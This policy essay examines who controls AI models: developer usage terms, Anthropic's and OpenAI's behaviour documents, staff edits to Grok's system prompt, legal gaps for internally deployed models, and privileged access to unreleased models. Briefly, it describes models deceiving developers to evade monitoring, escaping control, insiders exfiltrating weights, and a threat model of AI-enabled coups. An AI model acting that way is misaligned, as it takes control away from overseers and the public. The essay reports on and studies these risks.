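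In its usage policy, OpenAI justifies the restriction on safety grounds, since training on a model's outputs can pass on its capabilities without its safeguards. This is a good reason to stop a rival from copying a model's skill at finding security holes, and the accounts Anthropic described were fraudulent in any case. But it does little to explain why a bakery should need permission to sort its complaints, and it doesn't justify developers requiring consent from others when they don't get it themselves.

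The charge of hypocrisy is therefore fair on the question of consent. A developer could apply the same rule to itself and its customers either by asking permission of the people whose work it trains on, as it requires its customers to do, or by letting customers train on its outputs as freely as it trains on the web. OpenAI has partly done the first by buying licences from publishers such as News Corp. The second would be reckless for the most capable models but would have little downside for the bakery's model.

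These clauses do bind one group of people who control AI, the staff of rival developers. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, while saying it would still allow benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI's executives therefore faced a rule much like the one they impose on their own customers. But Anthropic was enforcing the rule to protect its business, so a customer such as a bakery gained nothing from it.

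### Can a model refuse its own developer?

Training a model to refuse requests can stop an executive only if the developer wants the model to refuse the company's own people too. Anthropic and OpenAI each address this in a document on how their models should behave.

Anthropic is more direct about when its model should refuse the developer. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. More generally, Claude may act as a conscientious objector and decline to take part in something it judges seriously wrong. It should also doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, which matters if an employee uses the company's name to try to get round a refusal.

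OpenAI ranks the instructions its models receive. In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, nobody can override the highest-ranked rules in a conversation, including OpenAI when it writes the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. These rules include bans on helping with weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance. OpenAI also tells its models not to treat the company's revenue as a goal of their own. It says less than Anthropic about what a model should do if the developer itself behaves badly.

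Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec would both give users some protection against an executive who types an improper request into a public model. But neither covers every model. Anthropic's applies only to its mainline, generally available models, and the company says it trains some specialised models differently. OpenAI's describes the models behind its products. An executive could avoid both by using a helpful-only model.

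Each company can also rewrite its document. OpenAI asked more than a thousand people around the world about model behaviour in 2025 and changed some passages as a result, and Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and from its own models, but neither gives outsiders a vote. Anthropic also asks Claude not to use lying or sabotage to resist retraining, even when it disagrees, because training may go wrong without anyone noticing and people must be able to correct the model. That is sensible, but it means that if Claude refuses a request from Anthropic, it should not resist being retrained to comply.

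As with the mayor's lawn-watering ban, it matters a lot whether such a change applies to everyone. If Anthropic retrained the public Claude to help with a seizure of power, millions of users could notice the difference, and many employees would have to help or at least know about it. Training a separate version for a few insiders would attract far less attention.

### The changes to Grok's prompt

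Editing a system prompt takes much less work than retraining a model, and one person can do it. In February 2025, users of Grok found that its prompt told it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk owned the company that made Grok. Igor Babuschkin, one of the company's co-founders, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. The company reversed it.

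Another such incident occurred on 14 May 2025, when Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, began answering questions about unrelated subjects with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that somebody had altered the prompt at about 3:15 on the morning of the 14th, in breach of its internal policies, to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The company already had a review procedure for prompt changes, which this person had bypassed. xAI did not name the person or announce any penalty, although a user who bypassed Grok's safeguards could have lost their account.

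xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that anyone could inspect them. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

The extra checks address the risk of an employee acting alone. Publishing the prompts also puts some check on the people who can authorise a change. In July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler in replies on X, reporters could see from the published prompts that xAI had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and had then removed that instruction. Publication has limits, because xAI chooses what to post, and it blamed much of the July episode on a separate change in the code that fed instructions to Grok. Still, users could compare at least some of xAI's instructions with Grok's replies, which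 they can't do when a company keeps its prompts secret.

### Meta's cross-check

Companies can also exempt favoured users. The best-documented case is Facebook, where moderators and automated systems remove posts that break the platform's rules. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal documents, that a programme called *cross-check* had shielded celebrities, politicians and other prominent people from normal enforcement. By 2020 it covered 5.8 million users.

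Facebook could immediately take down an ordinary user's post if it broke the rules, but a rule-breaking post by someone on the list usually stayed up until further reviewers had looked at it. For a time, some accounts were exempt from enforcement altogether. In 2019 a star footballer posted nude pictures of a woman without her consent. They stayed online for more than a day, and tens of millions of people saw them.

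The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its content decisions, published an opinion on cross-check in December 2022. Meta told the Board that it tried to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day, so even a small error rate would mean many wrongful removals. The Board accepted that some posts deserve a second look. But it found that Meta had designed the programme largely to serve its business interests, that reviews took more than five days on average, and that Meta had not tracked whether they made its decisions more accurate. Most people see a post in its first few days, so leaving it up that long gave listed users much of the benefit of an outright exemption.

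The Board's 32 recommendations to Meta included hiding seriously harmful posts while reviewers considered them, and separating people whose speech matters for human rights, such as journalists, from people who matter to the company's business. A journalist whose opponents file false complaints against her has a reason for extra review that a pop star with a large following does not.

These recommendations did not bind Meta. In March 2023 it agreed to adopt 26 of them in whole or in part. It declined to publicly label the accounts that received special treatment, arguing that this would make their owners targets. A user who saw a post that plainly broke the rules still could not tell whether Meta had judged it acceptable or was giving its author extra time.

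## Do AI laws cover models used only inside the company?

Many AI laws apply when a company sells or releases something, so a model used only inside the company can fall outside them. Usage policies have the same limit because they cover a company's products and services. A statute could fill that gap if it covered internal use, since an executive can't waive a statute for herself.

Suppose that in January 2027 a company finishes training a powerful model and decides never to release it. For a year its researchers use a helpful-only version to automate their work. The model designs experiments, writes code and starts training runs for the company's next chatbot, and the researchers retrain it every week on the latest results. Most of them work in San Francisco, some in New York and a few in Dublin. In December the company deletes the model and replaces it with a better one. Which laws applied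 to the deleted model during that year?

### Laws written for products

Product law usually starts to apply when a manufacturer puts something on sale. This works well for a product like a toaster, because a prototype can hurt very few people, and many people will notice if the toaster catches fire once it is on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare four frameworks for advanced AI: the European Union's AI Act together with its code of practice, a California law, a New York law, and a bill in the US Congress. They argue that all four carry over assumptions from product law, such as that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it, and that the danger comes from customers.

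The research model doesn't fit these assumptions. The company is using it and developing it at the same time. It has fewer safeguards than the public chatbot, and it can edit the developer's code and start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. It may also be more capable. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, cites a finding by METR, which tests AI models, that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their best public ones in early 2026.

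Kwon and Casper identify three gaps, each of which they find to some degree in all four frameworks. One gap is in scope: it may be unclear whether a law covers internal use, or the law may exempt research without defining where research ends.

The timing gap arises because regulators assess a model at fixed points, while an internal model can change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system's abilities may be quite different, although the company never judged any single change big enough to report. A public product changes less often, because customers complain when an update breaks something they depend on.

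To show that a law covers a company, a regulator may need to know how much computing power the company used or what its model can do. But the regulator has no right to demand those facts until it has shown that the law covers the company. When a model is public, users, journalists and rival firms supply much of this information. Regulators of other dangerous industries don't wait for outsiders to supply it. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

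### The EU AI Act

The AI Act treats *AI systems* and *general-purpose AI models* differently. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. A system is one or more models plus the interface, tools and hardware that let them do something. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies that place either on the EU market. It also applies the Act to companies that *put into service* an AI system, but it does not use that phrase for general-purpose models.

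Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo takes supplying to mean making available, so the company supplies the research tool when it gives it to its Dublin staff. This is a strong argument, since it is hard to see what "own use" could mean if a company's use of its own system doesn't count.

The Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the Union, so it might apply even if only the San Francisco office ran the tool and sent the results to Dublin. The Act would probably not cover a company that kept both the tool and its results away from its European offices.

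Even if the Act covers the system, the company may not have to do much. The Act's heavier duties on systems apply mainly to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and AI research is not on the list. The duties that would matter here are those on general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, whose providers must assess and reduce large-scale dangers. These duties start when the company places the model on the market, and a company that uses its model only internally has not done that in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

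Pistillo's best argument relies on recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Under this recital, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Researchers can do little with weights until someone connects them to code, data and computers, so most models in serious internal use would qualify. Kwon and Casper make the same argument but cite an earlier version of Pistillo's work for it, so their agreement adds little independent support.

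Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that internal use could itself count as placing a model on the market. The Act defines making something available on the market to include supplying it for use "in the course of a commercial activity", and an EU regulation on deforestation defines that phrase to include use in a trader's own business. But he concedes that this reading strains the natural meaning of "placing on the market" and would leave little difference between that and "putting into service".

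The best argument against coverage comes from the same recital, which exempts a company's own model from these duties when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The company would argue that its research model was not essential, because its human researchers could have built the next chatbot without it, only more slowly. This argument is much stronger for the start of the year than for the end, because a regulator could reply that by the autumn the model was writing most of the training code, and that the company could not have launched the chatbot on time without it.

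Pistillo discusses this exemption only in a footnote. His argument for covering general-purpose models depends on recital 97, so it is hard to see how someone who favours coverage could use that argument and still dismiss the recital's exemption on the ground that a recital cannot override the articles. Pistillo makes that objection to a different recital, which seems to widen the exemption for science. It seems better to accept the whole of recital 97 and argue over what is essential. The European Commission's guidelines give some support to coverage, because their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for "internal processes", presumably those that don't meet the conditions of the exemption.

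The executive who profiles her neighbour would not qualify for the exemption, because her file on him clearly affects his rights. But the duties that would then apply would do little to help him, because they concern large-scale risks. He would do better to rely on data-protection law.

### The Act's two research exemptions

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. The exemption would cover the training of the research model and the early tests. On Pistillo's reading, it ends once staff start using the model for their work, because the company has then put it into service. The article is harder to apply to the weekly retraining, which is development but continues while the model is in use.

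Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The Act does not define scientific research, but recital 25 distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research, which loses its exemption when the system goes into service.

To distinguish scientific from product-oriented research, Pistillo borrows from the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under that regulation, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes work such as scaling up a factory process. By analogy, training a small model to study its inner workings or to show how a dangerous behaviour might arise would be scientific. Using a model to get more out of the company's chips, or to improve how the company trains its products, would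 be product-oriented.

Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has weaknesses. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and EU data-protection law counts even privately funded technological development as scientific research. A discovery made out of curiosity may also soon be used in a product. But these points don't help the company much, because "sole" means that science must be the only purpose, and the company used its model to build a chatbot for sale, even if the work was also scientific.

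Pistillo adds that leaving out general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act would cover a narrow tool that a company used internally but not the company's most capable model. This argument is somewhat persuasive because EU courts interpret laws partly by their purpose. But as of May 2026, he still called the Act's application to internal deployment an open question.

### What the Code of Practice adds

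The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. Its safety chapter covers a case much like the research model. Signatories must assess a model's systemic risks throughout its life, and may keep developing or using it only if they find those risks acceptable. The chapter lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A signatory's report on a model must also describe how people use it to develop other models.

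The Code applies only to models that the Act already covers, so the dispute over recital 97 affects the Code too. If a company plans to release a model, its duties also cover the period before release. It is unclear whether the Code covers a model that the company never plans to release.

Kwon and Casper say that for purely internal models, regulators would mostly receive a company's general safety framework, because the company owes the detailed report only when it places a model on the market. This seems inconsistent with their own reading of recital 97. If building a research model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the company owes the detailed report; if not, it probably owes nothing under the Code for that model.

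Signatories also define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. They must update a report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has new tools, but they judge for themselves whether the change has undermined their case that the model is safe. A company that retrains its model every week could make fifty changes in a year and consider each one minor.

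### California and New York

AI laws in California and New York both explicitly address internal use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the legislature passed the act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, then signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough. The substantially rewritten final text closely follows California's law, though Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes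 a few important differences.

Both laws apply to *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Suppose the company and its research model meet both conditions.

Both states define deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A developer that deploys a new frontier model must publish a report on it. The company never deploys the research model, so it does not have to publish this report.

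The rules on internal use are separate and concern only *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an AI system committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or a model escaping its developer's control. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count.

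A large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of these risks from internal use. The final New York text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is somewhat stricter than California's.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) |
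|---|---|---|
| Who receives the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to |
| Who else in government may see them | The act lets officials pass on incident and employee reports but doesn't mention the summaries | Other government bodies, including the attorney general |
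| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Registration | None | A statement filed before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes, mainly for staff who work on critical safety risks | None in the act |
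| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Kwon and Casper describe the summaries as quarterly in both states, but that is only the default. A California company could tell the Office of Emergency Services in writing that it will report every six months instead, as long as that schedule is reasonable. In New York, the state's office would have to agree to the change.

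The company would therefore have to cover the research model in its framework and send summaries to both states during the year it uses the model internally. The framework must also describe how the company reviews the dangers before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper criticise both laws for not defining that word. A year of automated research is extensive on any sensible reading, so the vagueness matters mostly in the first weeks, when a few researchers are trying the model out. New York's office can make rules, so it could define the word. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to several definitions each year, but "extensively" isn't one of them.

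A more serious weakness, which Kwon and Casper also stress, is that the states receive summaries without the underlying test results and cannot independently check them. Both laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a regulator who sees only the summary may never learn that it is false. New York's registration helps only a little, because it gives the office the company's owners and contacts but not a list of the models the company runs. The penalty for failing to register can reach $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million.

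A company must also report critical safety incidents, even if they involve a model it has never released. Most of these involve death or injury, but a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If the research model did this in June, the company would have to tell California within 15 days of discovering it, and New York within 72 hours.

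### Who can see the reports

The public would see very little of this. Both states exempt the summaries and incident reports from their public-records laws, and both must limit which of their own staff can see the summaries. The reason given in California's act is that such documents could threaten public safety. Starting in 2027, California will publish an annual report on incidents, with combined figures and no names.

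This secrecy weakens Downward Equalization, the idea that inequality at one level is less objectionable if people are equals at a higher level that can regulate it. Californians elect the governor and attorney general on equal terms, but they can't read the summaries, so they can't easily judge whether the officials who read them are doing their job. There are good reasons to hide a description of how a model might help someone make a weapon, but less reason to hide that a company has been running an unreleased model for a year.

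Both laws partly bind companies to their own rules. A large developer must comply with the framework it has written, and the attorney general can sue if it does not. The company can rewrite the framework whenever it likes, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. However, the framework deals only with catastrophes, so an executive who used the research model to compile a file on her neighbour would break neither state's law on frontier models.

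Employees may be the only people outside management who know how a company uses an unreleased model. California's AI law bars companies from punishing staff who manage critical safety risks and report a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The developer must share those concerns with its officers and directors every quarter, but not with an officer or director whom the concern accuses. A researcher in California who doesn't work on safety would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, while the RAISE Act wouldn't protect such a researcher in New York.

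### The federal proposal

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Federal officials could therefore learn far more about a model than officials in California or New York can from a summary.

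Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill's duty to participate arguably covers a company that only uses its model internally, if automated research counts as use in interstate or foreign commerce. But the bill enforces this duty by banning developers from deploying a system without complying, and it defines deploying as releasing the system, or giving access to it, outside the developer's custody. In the case of the research model, the ban would only stop the company from releasing a model it never planned to release, and the Department of Energy would not know that there was anything to request.

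One remedy Kwon and Casper mention is to restrict a company's external releases until it shows that it is complying internally. That would give the company a strong reason to cooperate, because it wants to sell the chatbot that the research model helped to build.

### The case for a research exemption

Developers have good reasons to want freedom for research. They often can't tell what a new model can do until they experiment with it, and having to file an assessment before every experiment could discourage the tests that uncover dangers. Their staff are known and accountable, unlike anonymous customers, and the company controls the computers. Developers also worry that rivals or foreign spies will get hold of whatever they tell a government. The New York State Senate accepted some of this reasoning for universities, since the RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges in the state when they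 do academic research on AI models. A company scientist running the same experiment as a professor could fairly object to not being exempt.

Fear of leaks justifies keeping reports confidential, as both states already do, but not exempting companies from filing them. Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear and drug regulators also handle commercial secrets.

The argument about experiments is stronger, but it supports doing research on a model more than using the model to get work done. Kwon and Casper suggest that a law could consider what a system does instead of what the company calls it, and apply if the company relies on the system's work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs it with reduced safeguards. If the company had switched off its research model in the second week of January, it would have lost an experiment, but by June it relied on the model's work, and switching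 it off would have delayed the next chatbot.

But a regulator would have to take the company's word for how much it relied on the model. Kwon and Casper's alternative is for a company's duties to begin once the total computing power it has used to run a model passes a threshold. A regulator could verify that more easily, although the threshold would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. The threshold could also end a research exemption. The company could experiment freely at first, but its duties would begin once it passed the threshold, even if it still called the work research.

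The chemicals regulation that Pistillo uses suggests a further condition, that the model be used in a controlled setting. The regulation treats scientific research leniently partly because scientists work under controlled conditions that limit people's exposure to the substance. A developer can make much the same argument for a model it tests on isolated computers, but the argument is harder to make for a helpful-only model that can edit the company's code and start its training runs.

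## Who gets access to models that the public cannot use?

People with privileged access may get a model before its release, use a stronger model than any the company sells, or use a version with fewer safeguards. Early access ends when the company releases the model. Staff can keep using stronger models than the public indefinitely, because they are often working with the next model by the time one is released. Access to a version with fewer safeguards can also continue after release, since the public gets only the version with more safeguards.

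An executive who wants a profile of her neighbour needs only a model that won't refuse, and a year-old one would be good enough. A mathematician would care more about how capable the model is. According to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, which relays a report by Axios, an unreleased version of Claude helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If the proof holds up, anyone working on the same problem with the public Claude was at a serious disadvantage, even though no model had refused their requests.

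### Why staff use helpful-only models

Testers need helpful-only models to find out how much help a criminal would get if he got past the refusals, either by rewording his request or by stealing the weights and training the refusals away. Developers also use these models to write examples of dangerous answers for training their classifiers.

An insider could misuse such a model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* gives two examples: an employee who has a model send its own weights to a foreign government, and one who removes its safety filters and uses it for a large cyberattack. Such an employee would once have needed skilled colleagues, any of whom might have objected or reported the plan. A public model can partly replace that check by refusing, but a helpful-only model does not refuse. The company can record what its staff type,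 which should deter a junior engineer but is less likely to deter an executive who decides who reads the records. Transformer also describes AI companies' security as poor, so a thief who broke in might get the same access as the staff.

### How far ahead are the internal models?

The best evidence comes from METR, the organisation that tests AI models. It spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, designed the original index to put the results of many different tests on one scale. It assumes that a model's expected score on a test is

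score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, α is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should get half marks. A statistical procedure finds the values that best fit all the known results, so two models can have comparable values of *C* even if they took different tests.

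The scale has no true zero, so a five-point lead doesn't make a model 5 per cent better. The lead is meaningful only when compared with how fast scores rise. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's figures, puts the trend up to Claude Opus 4.5 at about 15.5 points a year. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

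In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's chart of Anthropic's internal and public models to calculate the gap between them for each day from late February to late September 2026. The best internal model was ahead by about five points on average. Variations on the calculation gave averages from 4.5 to 5.4, the highest of which allows for the weeks when the public lost access to one of the models. Anthropic took nearly four months to gain five points at its old rate of progress, but takes about two months at the new rate. The two-month figure matches METR's earlier finding that companies' best internal models were on average two months ahead in early 2026.

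Other figures make Brinton's estimate believable. *Over eight months of progress in two* includes a graph that shows Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, scoring about 153 and Claude Mythos Preview about 161. Most Anthropic employees could use an early version of Mythos Preview by late February, when Opus 4.6 was still the company's best public model, so the gap may have started at close to eight points. By Anthropic's measurements, the next public model, Opus 4.7, was only four or five points behind Mythos Preview.

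The estimate may still overstate or understate the privilege of Anthropic's staff. It compares them with Anthropic's customers, who can also buy models from OpenAI or Google. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that Anthropic's index contains more programming tasks than Epoch's, and outside estimates of Mythos on Epoch's index show no comparable jump. METR warns that AECI covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. But the estimate could be too low because METR dated each internal model from the day most employees could use it, and a few people presumably had it sooner.

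The index also doesn't measure how much people use a model. In a remark that the blogger thezvi quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, loosely put the computing power that AI companies devote to their own use of AI at 10,000 times what ordinary users get. Anthropic staff who used the best internal model told METR that it made them around 12 times as productive on average, about double what they had reported for an earlier model. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them casually in polls on the company's chat system.

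The delay sometimes lasted more than two months. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. An OpenAI model that became known for its mathematics in May was in use inside the company by about 11 May and was still unreleased on 20 July. By late September, most Anthropic employees could use a model that METR calls Model 4, which was still unreleased when METR published its report. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days later, but METR's codenames do not show whether the two models are related.

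Outsiders know this much only because Anthropic invited METR in. In return, Anthropic could delete anything from the public report, and it deleted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair reason to hide a training method, but a weaker one for hiding how far ahead the internal models are. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also judged that Anthropic's own public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

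### Tiered releases in 2026

AI companies have also given some outsiders access to models that the public cannot use. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. Anthropic gave access to selected customers and to members of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, for defensive work on software that many people depend on. That month OpenAI also limited GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to customers it had vetted, according to *Твърде опасен за хората?*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg that relays one in *TIME*.

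In June Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, for wide public use, and as Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Mythos customers therefore get neither a stronger model nor earlier access than Fable customers, but their model refuses fewer requests. OpenAI divided GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Google withheld the whole of Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being on 30 September, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

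There is a good security case for staging releases like this. A model that can find a flaw for an engineer to repair can find the same flaw for a thief to exploit. If both get the model on the same day, the thief has the easier job, because he needs only one working flaw, while the engineer has to repair all of them and then persuade customers to install the repairs. Giving the engineer a few months' head start protects even people who have never heard of the model. Holding a model back can also hurt its developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that delaying Mythos had probably lost the company a large part of its lead, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is otherwise scathing about the company's pauses.

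The older practice of making a model refuse everyone also has drawbacks. Many chatbots won't say which mutations help the COVID virus spread, which frustrates scientists with good reasons to ask. Vesti.bg reports that James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, finds such refusals frustrating but right. With a vetted tier, a developer can answer those scientists without answering everyone.

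These arguments support giving particular people access for a particular job until it is done, but not letting a bank use a defensive tool for something else. They do little for a volunteer who maintains widely used software but isn't on the list, and they give no reason why the company should write the list. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation, told *TIME* that nobody lets companies decide how much poison they may put in a child's drinking water, and that a government should make such decisions even if it makes them badly.

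### When the government chooses the customers

In June 2026 the American government began to make some of those decisions. President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement, asking AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them. The administration finished its testing framework by the beginning of August but had not published it by mid-September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a company took part, though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had submitted Astra.

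Some secrecy makes sense, since a company that knew the exact test questions could train its model to answer them. But officials could publish the standard a model has to meet without revealing the questions. Unless that standard is public, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat two companies alike.

The government went much further with Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by turning off both models for everyone. A second letter on 26 June restored access for certain trusted partners, and Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the government never published any of this in the Federal Register, where American agencies normally announce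 their rules. Thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* points out that in the last days of the suspension, more than 100 American institutions could use Mythos again while the public still had no access to Fable.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. He found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. He told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity thought the suspension order had a factual basis. Officials may have known something he did not, but they never published their reasons, so outsiders could not test them.

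OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 government-approved customers, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. OpenAI did not name them. Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked the government "picking the customers".

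Leahy's argument for leaving such choices to government works best if the government makes them under public rules. A legal order sent as a private letter about two of one company's products, then followed by a list of approved users, is nearly the opposite of Hayek's general rules. The government was also in court with Anthropic over other matters at the time, so even an official acting in good faith would have had trouble proving it.

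Downward Equalization says Americans can take a little comfort in being able to vote out the administration that made the list, although they know too little about the list to judge it well. Foreign users have no vote, and a hospital in Lyon that had come to rely on Fable lost it overnight because of the American government. Officials may also be privileged users. Vesti.bg mentions reports that the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service, was already using Mythos in April.

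### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

Access to a strong model could also help someone take power by force. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even a dictator needs people such as soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that they can limit what he does by refusing. AI that surpassed the best human experts at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking would make many of these people unnecessary, especially if one company could run millions of copies at once.

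Davidson and his co-authors explain how a few people could come to control such a capability. Only a few organisations can afford to build the most advanced models. Once AI does most of the research, the leading organisation may extend its lead, because each model helps to build the next. Inside that organisation, a chief executive or an official could demand sole use of the best model on grounds of security or productivity. That person might have it design weapons without human staff who could alert the authorities, or take over military robots that the state already uses. The report adds that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when their leaders could stop other forces from intervening. Exclusive access would also make it easier to build secret loyalties into later models, because nobody else would have tools good enough to detect them.

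Forethought acknowledges that much of this depends on capabilities that did not exist when it published the report. A lead of two to four months in programming and similar tasks falls far short of an advantage over an army, and rival companies and governments have strong models of their own. Forethought replies that having several equally capable companies would reduce the danger but not remove it, since an executive or official inside one of them might still exploit his position.

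The evidence from Anthropic is most relevant to the claim that a leader can pull further ahead. If progress is twice as fast, a delay of the same number of months produces twice the lead in capability. METR also thinks that AI itself is probably causing most of the acceleration. It saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that judgement. This does not show that one company will leave the others behind, because its rivals may be accelerating too.

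The most worrying problem in practice seems to be that a would-be usurper and a responsible developer could both justify restricting a model by saying it is too dangerous for other people to have. Outsiders could tell them apart only by looking at who inside the company has access and what they do with it. The report recommends sharing powerful capabilities with several independent parties, which Glasswing does up to a point, although Anthropic chose the parties. On Kolodny's view, a large disparity of power can be objectionable even if the person who has it never uses it, so people don't have to wait for a coup before objecting.

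### Should companies do research only with released models?

In November 2026 more than two dozen sources described growing alarm inside the two leading companies to Mills (2026), who reported it in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The companies could keep their strongest models internal for good, though an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR had already criticised companies for testing models mainly before public release, as if only customers were at risk. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, also wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses. European law may apply to some models that a company never releases, according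 to Andrš (2026) in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, but it does not require anyone to share them.

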